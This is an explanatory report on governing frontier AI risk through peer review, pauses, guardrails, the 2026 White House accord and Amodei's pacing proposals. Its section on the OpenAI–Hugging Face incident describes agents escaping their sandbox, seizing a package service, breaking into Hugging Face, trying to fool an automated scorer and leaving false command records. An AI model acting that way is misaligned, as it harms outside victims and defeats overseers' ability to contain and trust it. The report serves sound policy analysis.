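# Peer review, pauses and guardrails as ways to manage AI risk, and the limits of voluntary safety commitments

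## What peer review, pauses and guardrails are, and what they are meant to prevent

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies, governments and campaigners have proposed three kinds of tool to prevent the serious harm the models might cause. In peer review, rival developers or outside experts inspect a developer's models or working practices. A pause stops some part of the work for a fixed time or until the developer meets a condition. Guardrails are engineering measures that limit what models can do, or laws that limit what companies may do. Much of what exists in December 2026 is voluntary, meaning that a developer has publicly promised it but no court or regulator can enforce the promise as such.

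### The risks at issue

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a short list of AI's dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that much of the current debate refers back to. One is misuse, where someone uses a capable model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon that they could not have managed alone. Another is loss of control, where a model pursues ends that neither its developers nor its users intended, and they cannot correct or stop it in time. Competition makes both worse, because a developer that fears a rival's next release has a commercial reason to cut its testing short. If every developer reasons this way, all of them end up less careful than any of them would like, a result usually called a race to the bottom.

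Amodei worries more about control than he used to because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors with less and less human work. He says AI progress accelerated sharply around the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. If he is right, developers have less and less time between a model's first alarming behaviour and the arrival of a much stronger successor.

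*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and manage their models. It ties the risk of misuse to which safeguards they install and how they test them. It ties the risk of losing control to how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they would choose, or be required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

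### Who acts, on what, and when

A developer can cause or prevent harm at three points in a model's life: training, internal use and release. Training is the long computation that sets the model's parameters, and its first large stage is called pretraining. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, often for research, before any customer has seen it. Release gives outsiders access. A model can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it, so the tendency of public debate to focus on release is a mistake.

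The simplest kind of peer review is a test of a finished model shortly before release. In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body for such tests, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. These tests come late, after training and perhaps after months of internal use. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, would also see the earlier stages.

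Anthropic gave an example of a pause on 30 November 2026. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. It will wait longer if the improvements fall short in January. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after a new top model finishes training, during which staff may use the model for safety and security work but not to make the next generation more capable. This wait applies to internal use, and customers would not notice it.

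A "pause" can mean stopping one step of a developer's work or stopping AI development as a whole. Amodei opposes the second kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Pacing is compatible with stopping one step for six weeks, because the developer's work as a whole continues, but more slowly. People who campaign for a pause usually want far more than that to stop, and some want it to stop permanently. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

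"Guardrail" can mean a technical safeguard or a legal rule, and speakers often conflate the two. A technical safeguard is something a developer builds into a model or puts around it, such as filters, monitoring, isolation from the internet, or training that makes the model refuse certain requests. OpenAI, for instance, runs its public products with classifiers, separate programs meant to keep models out of high-risk cyber activity. Such a safeguard works or fails every time someone runs the model. A legal rule is a duty that a legislature or regulator imposes and backs with a penalty. Amodei has called for a rule that would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society.

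Guardrails can be technical filters or laws, and a law may require a filter. A filter can fail because a clever user or model gets around it, while a law can fail because nobody enforces it and companies ignore it. Politicians who dismiss guardrails generally object to the laws, not the filters.

### Promise, framework, contract, statute, treaty

Any of these tools can have a weak or a strong basis, and a public promise is a weak one. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Its text is 308 words long. In early December the signatories added some dates, agreeing to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according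 to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

If a signatory broke its commitments, its own staff and the auditor it had hired would be best placed to notice. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that there is no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, so a breach leads mostly to embarrassment. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

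In a published safety framework, a developer promises to add stronger safeguards or stop when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. This detail lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with its written commitments. But the developer runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the document. This is a weakness even when a company behaves well. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos earlier in 2026 over cybersecurity risks, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, sees the episode as a reminder of how much depends on the discretion of a few executives.

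A contract at least contains terms that another party has agreed to. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reached an agreement with OpenAI in July 2026 before its staff reviewed the records of an incident there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the two agreed on seven questions, that OpenAI could redact non-public information, and that there was no payment. Only the two parties can readily tell when one of them breaks terms like these, and only they can do much about it. Either can walk away, or sue where the terms allow it, and METR can state in print that OpenAI redacted something important. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not much better placed because, as Hatheway notes, it works through voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline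 terms it dislikes.

A statute applies to a company whether or not the company agreed to it. A regulator with the right powers can demand documents, fine a developer or order it to stop. Hatheway compares this to medicine, where American drug companies must run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's framework. Enforcement still requires inspectors who can recognize a breach, and she observes that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

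A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. Amodei compares such a treaty to the Cold War agreements that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). No court can force a great power to comply, so if one side breaches the treaty, the other will probably stop complying too. It must first discover the breach, which requires verification, meaning a way to check that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore want the United States to speed up work on verification technology before anyone needs it.

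A company's voluntary promise can be more demanding than a law, so we can't judge how much a commitment requires by how binding it is.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Much of the heat in the current debate comes from an incident in July 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent (a model using tools to carry out a task) ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it was supposed to have no open route to the internet and no contact with other agents. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and attributes most of the activity to the research model.

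The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

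By 8 July agents had built a new message board and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July separate activity inside OpenAI's network set off its alarm. Its staff linked the two on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

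Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the target was out of scope.

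METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some were unintentionally impossible. Agents soon found a shortcut to the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers they had not reached in the intended way, so they tried to fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, but it also reports that most of them already had the correct answer, which fits METR's reading better than its own. The scorer did not check how answers were reached, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

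About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small trials, though they could not rule out having missed subtler cases. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer.

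Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the period under study. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise went or whether the planned remedies would be enough. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The headline counts are best treated as good estimates.

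The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's isolation measures could not contain models the company already had in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the filters on public products, because OpenAI had removed them for the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI still called it a "warning shot". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, adds that it might be the last one we get. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is just as misaligned, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. METR's investigation did not test that forecast.

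OpenAI shut the research model down and paused some of its training. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and the heads of the other leading developers endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Eleven weeks later there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### Four questions for any tool

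The July incident suggests asking of any review, pause or guardrail who can see a breach and who can stop it. Hugging Face, the victim, went public three days before OpenAI's own alarm sounded, and without that disclosure the connection might have taken longer to make. But seeing a breach is no use unless someone can act on it. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the run, but they let it continue despite the evidence of misbehaviour in front of them, and no outsider could overrule them.

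OpenAI also chose its own penalties for the breach it described in August. It quarantined the model, delayed training runs and tightened its security. Those measures are a real burden for a company competing with other developers. But a developer that sets its own penalty also decides when it has done enough, whereas an outside authority decides that when it imposes a fine or a court order.

Six American companies signed the White House accord, but no Chinese developer did. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He says American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and that beyond that point, developers who made no commitments would pull ahead.

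## The case for letting developers police themselves

Most supporters of self-policing accept that frontier models need testing and that a developer should sometimes hold one back, but they object to anyone else making that decision. President Trump told reporters on 29 September 2026 that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" among AI companies, according to WNYC's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes a post from two weeks before, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that each developer has good reason to go only as fast as safety allows and can do so without help.

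David Sacks put it more bluntly. He has backed Amodei's warnings, but in September he told the heads of the AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. The challenge is fair, since Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its next model in November. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, while Zuckerberg thinks careful companies win customers. Much of the case for self-policing depends on which of them is right about the market.

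### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September puts self-policing in writing. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to machines smarter than people. Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of the wording. Each company promised four layers of control and audit:

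1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
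4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

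Banks and public companies have long worked under a similar arrangement of internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* justifies this arrangement on the grounds that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. An accord that applied this principle to training as well as release could, in theory, have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

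However, the accord leaves much open. It sets no deadline and no common test, so each company can decide for itself what to examine and when. It names no auditor and does not define independence. It has no supervising agency or penalty behind it. It gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release, and the board committee has no set duty to stop one when an auditor finds something serious. The companies do not have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to take their word that they passed.

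Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a weak audit could still satisfy the accord. An audit firm helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and issues a favourable report. Customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that nothing in the accord prevents such an audit.

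Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility of legal enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might punish a company for misleading the public if it promised "robust internal controls" and then failed to provide them. Such a case would be hard to win, because a company could argue that almost any serious effort counts as "robust". Cato, a free-market think tank that broadly likes the accord, asks who would decide what the word means.

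Trump had also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). In his announcement, Trump said the group would coordinate federal work on AI but did not mention any power to enforce the accord.

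The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the count began with Clayton's appointment. It will also recommend how the federal government can use its existing powers to respond better to hacks and other incidents. Officials said the group would leave the main job of managing risk to the industry, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

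Members of the group met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines. The companies promised to hire an auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for putting their controls in place by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, Reuters reports. These deadlines are for hiring people and writing documents, and the companies announced no date by which an auditor must finish an audit. Still, anyone can ask them in January who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

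### Who knows the models best

Trump's main argument for self-policing is that outsiders would struggle to inspect frontier models. "They're very complex," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Huang argues that safety is a matter of engineering, not law, and that people can control AI systems because people build them. There's a lot of truth in his first claim, since a government inspector who arrived at OpenAI tomorrow would know far less about its models than the staff who trained them. But building a system doesn't mean people can control it, since people also built the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

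A developer can know about a danger and still ignore it. The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had the knowledge it needed, but its executives failed to act on it. The developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to put inspectors inside the company, where they can learn from its staff, rather than to do without inspectors.

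METR's investigation in August suggests that skilled outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident if the developer gives them access to its records. A better test of how much outsiders can find would be to plant faults in a model, give it to both the company's own team and an outside team, and compare what each found.

### Customers and lawsuits

Zuckerberg argues that people will stop using an agent that ignores their instructions, and that a developer whose system causes harm will face legal liability. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that his main example is Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait too. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators, and says Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users, not to "racing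 towards recursive self-improvement". He thinks other developers could make the same commitment.

Market pressure works best on faults that customers can see. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor. But Hugging Face was harmed by a test inside OpenAI, not by a product it had bought, so switching suppliers would not have protected it. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the sale an externality. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, raises this objection when he says that developers' unsafe decisions have costs "borne by the American people". Meta's incentives did not prevent problems there either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Meta has disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

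Lawsuits could make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Clayton says existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Trump likewise says "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI (Business Standard, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

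The law is still unsettled. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence under a Californian law against computer intrusion. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it is unclear which laws might apply to harm from its chatbots. A ruling against OpenAI would considerably strengthen the case for self-policing, because it would give every developer a financial reason to contain its agents. But a company pays damages only after the harm is done, and no company could cover the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

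Zuckerberg's claim about customers could be checked against contract renewals and sales figures without waiting for the courts. If he is right, business customers should have moved away from OpenAI after July, or at least demanded better terms.

### Whether rules age too fast

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, says technical progress has helped make the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI "obsolete". This is a serious problem for some kinds of law. If Congress had prescribed a particular test for dangerous models two years ago, companies might now be spending money on a test that every model passes or that detects none of the dangerous behaviour.

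That objection is much weaker against a law that requires developers to have effective controls and let a qualified outsider test them. National Law Review argues that such a duty would stay useful longer than detailed instructions for building a model, because regulators and auditors could update the tests without changing the duty. The accord's four layers are already general enough for Congress to enact them in this form.

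Clayton's comparison with aviation also supports the other side. He says the United States promoted aviation and safety together and wants to do the same with AI, but American aviation has a regulator that certifies aircraft and can ground them. Aircraft have changed enormously under that regulator, which has updated its rules as they developed.

### Capture and abuse of power

Some critics worry more about who would write a safety law than about what it would contain. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. An AI law might require every developer of a capable model to get a licence and pay for months of testing, which Google could easily afford but a start-up might not. The officials who design the tests would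 also need technical advice, and the obvious people to ask work for the largest developers and would naturally recommend what their companies already do. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that hurt start-ups.

The accord has the same weakness. Six large companies will meet to write the standards, and the Cato Institute concedes that smaller developers will have no part in writing them, even though the standards may eventually govern them. Cato likes that developers can pick an auditor without a government licence, which removes one barrier to entry. But a legislature can exempt small developers and hear from them in public, and the signatories don't have to do either.

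A rule that benefits Anthropic may still be a good one. To judge it, we'd need to know what it costs a small developer, how many new developers enter the market after it takes effect, and how much harm it prevents. Researchers could measure the first two quite easily. The third is much harder to measure because prevented harm can't be observed directly.

Cato also fears that the government will abuse its power, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it regards as a de facto market ban. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants officials to be able to block a release, since an administration could use that power against a company it dislikes. But the lack of a law hasn't protected Anthropic, and Cato itself complains that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. A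 statute could set those limits and let the company appeal to a court, so the risk of abuse is a reason to draft the law carefully.

### The race with China

Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". Clayton agrees that "the risk of not being first is high", and thinks that leading will help America deal with AI's other dangers. If Chinese developers would use a long American pause to catch up, the race is a strong argument against one. It is a much weaker argument against audits, which Trump has endorsed and which need not delay a model by much. Trump also says that America is "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead has time for some extra testing. Evidence could settle how large the lead is and how long a given safeguard would delay a model.

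### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a different reason for resisting drastic measures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and getting people to use them. A developer may improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise work around the new machines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, courts, insurers and regulators will have time to notice problems and respond.

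Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience (preparing society to withstand and recover from failures) to tight limits on who may build powerful models, which they worry would concentrate AI in a few hands. This supports Trump and Zuckerberg's opposition to a mandated slowdown, but not leaving everything to developers. Ordinary institutions include regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

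The Hugging Face attack is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because slow adoption gave no protection against a model that OpenAI never meant to release. They could fairly reply that the damage was small and that ordinary security work dealt with it. But recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a developer, and it would not depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI. To settle that part of the dispute, we would need to know how much of the developers' own research AI now does and whether AI is speeding that research up, which figures on business adoption don't show.

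Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might outgrow ordinary institutions, but they agreed that transparency and auditing are worthwhile and that governments should watch for a developer whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

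## The case for a slower pace, begun by developers and then required by law

Dario Amodei also wants governments to watch for a developer whose AI is rapidly improving itself, but he would let them slow it down as well. He favours a slower pace rather than a halt, and wants developers to adopt it voluntarily before a law requires it of all of them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have made similar proposals, but they differ from Amodei on what to limit and who should decide.

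### What extra time would be good for

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023, because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that year could barely act as agents and had little ability to deceive or hack. Amodei writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The extra time would help much less if what researchers learn from today's models doesn't hold for much stronger ones.

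His other premise is that AI is speeding up AI research, and some evidence now supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since a lot of the code may do little to improve the next model. METR's estimate is more useful. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. They credited much of the increase to help from AI. Even this smaller increase leaves safety researchers about half as long to study each level of ability before the next one arrives.

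By late July 2026, many employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for a way to slow down. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. The letter was probably easier to sign because people could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing on when to have one. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people argued over whether it made sense to prepare at all, and that many grew far more alarmed as they learned about the Hugging Face attack. In September, Amodei took up the letter's phrase and went further, calling for developers to slow down now.

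### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for starting with voluntary steps, which he calls the "race to the top", predates the present alarm. He argues that a company that behaves responsibly and still succeeds shows its rivals that they could do the same, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes them to copy it. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

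TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* has evidence both for and against the idea that rivals will follow a developer's example. After Anthropic adopted a safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. But in the summer of 2022, Amodei held back the first version of Claude for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race, and the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Rivals have copied Anthropic's policies more readily than its delays, as we'd expect, since a policy document costs little to produce and a delay loses sales. This is a good reason not to rely on developers' example alone.

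Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying in front. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration. On his blog, thezvi, he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still nowhere near good enough. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep part of its influence.

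To settle this, we'd need to know how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying a few months behind, and how much faster its rivals work because it is ahead. Both are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic in it. Amodei says his company's record supports the strategy, but it is much easier to count the policies that rivals copied than to measure how much Anthropic sped them up.

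### The three steps of September

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models, but could not block anything. They make other commitments checkable, because an outsider who reads only published documents can't tell whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other developers.

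In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their agreement could hold back a whole generation of models. Amodei warns that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

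In the third step, governments would seek limits that also cover authoritarian states, as far as those limits can be verified. Amodei would keep export controls in place during the negotiations. He doesn't insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

### Five principles for a law

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency rules, and it backed such bills in California, New York and Illinois. In June of that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly. He no longer thought transparency was enough. He called for mandatory outside tests, similar to American aircraft inspections, and for an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model.

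The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's framework from that month covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would fall well below these limits, which partly addresses the fear that a safety law would shut them out. They could still struggle if they grew large enough to compete with Anthropic.

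The essay of 30 November adds limits on speed. Mynavi News sets out its five principles, which divide power as follows.

| Principle | Who would decide | What they could block |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training, internal use and release, with public disclosure of serious incidents | The developer writes the assessment | Nothing on its own |
| Mandatory testing and auditing | A government agency or outside bodies it licenses run the tests, and the authorities rule on the results | Training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
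| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators judge how well the developer's safety measures work | Nothing directly |
| A waiting period of about 60 to 90 days | The law sets the period, and an agency can extend it | Use of a much more capable new model to improve its successors |
| Safety standards that rise with a model's ability | The authorities judge whether the developer meets the standard | Training or deployment of a model that falls short |

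The second and fifth principles are the strongest. The second would require officials to find that a particular model is too dangerous. The fifth would put more of the burden on developers, who would have to meet the standard set for a given level of ability once their model reached it. The power to block training is the boldest part of the plan and the hardest to use well, because officials would have to judge a model before it exists, using the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models.

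Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum in most areas, so that states can demand more. He also wants existing liability to remain, so a company that followed every rule but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused.

### The waiting period

Developers already use AI to build AI, and Amodei doesn't want to ban this entirely. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes him describing a range of such uses. At one end, models write code that filters training data or makes chips run more efficiently. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which then builds another, without people intervening or understanding what is going on. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

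The waiting period is Amodei's attempt to separate the two. After training a model with significantly greater abilities, a developer could not use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. The developer's researchers would spend that time studying the new model. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

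If each generation of models needs help from the one before, a wait of *w* days allows at most 365/*w* generations a year, however quickly AI does the rest of the work. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait makes a modest difference while people still need many months to build each generation, but a much larger one if AI cuts that time to weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears.

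Even four generations a year could be alarmingly fast if each were much more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. He is right that the wait limits how often a new model can contribute to its successor but not how large each improvement may be, so the other principles would have to address the size of the improvements.

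Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out on itself would give humanity only 84 more days, supposing that six more generations would take AI beyond the company's control. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could make a large difference. Both calculations assume that nothing else advances during the wait, but developers could keep using their older models for research, so the real gain would be smaller.

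Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his rivals do. Amodei replies that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how much good the lead does, a question the race to the top leaves open.

A statute would also need to define "significantly greater". Otherwise a developer could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, each just below the threshold. The statute could address this by measuring the total gain since the last model that went through a wait. Safety work raises a similar problem, because a model that fixes faults in training software for safety reasons may also make the next model cheaper to train. Embedded evaluators could read the records of what a new model worked on, so the fourth principle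 depends heavily on the third.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

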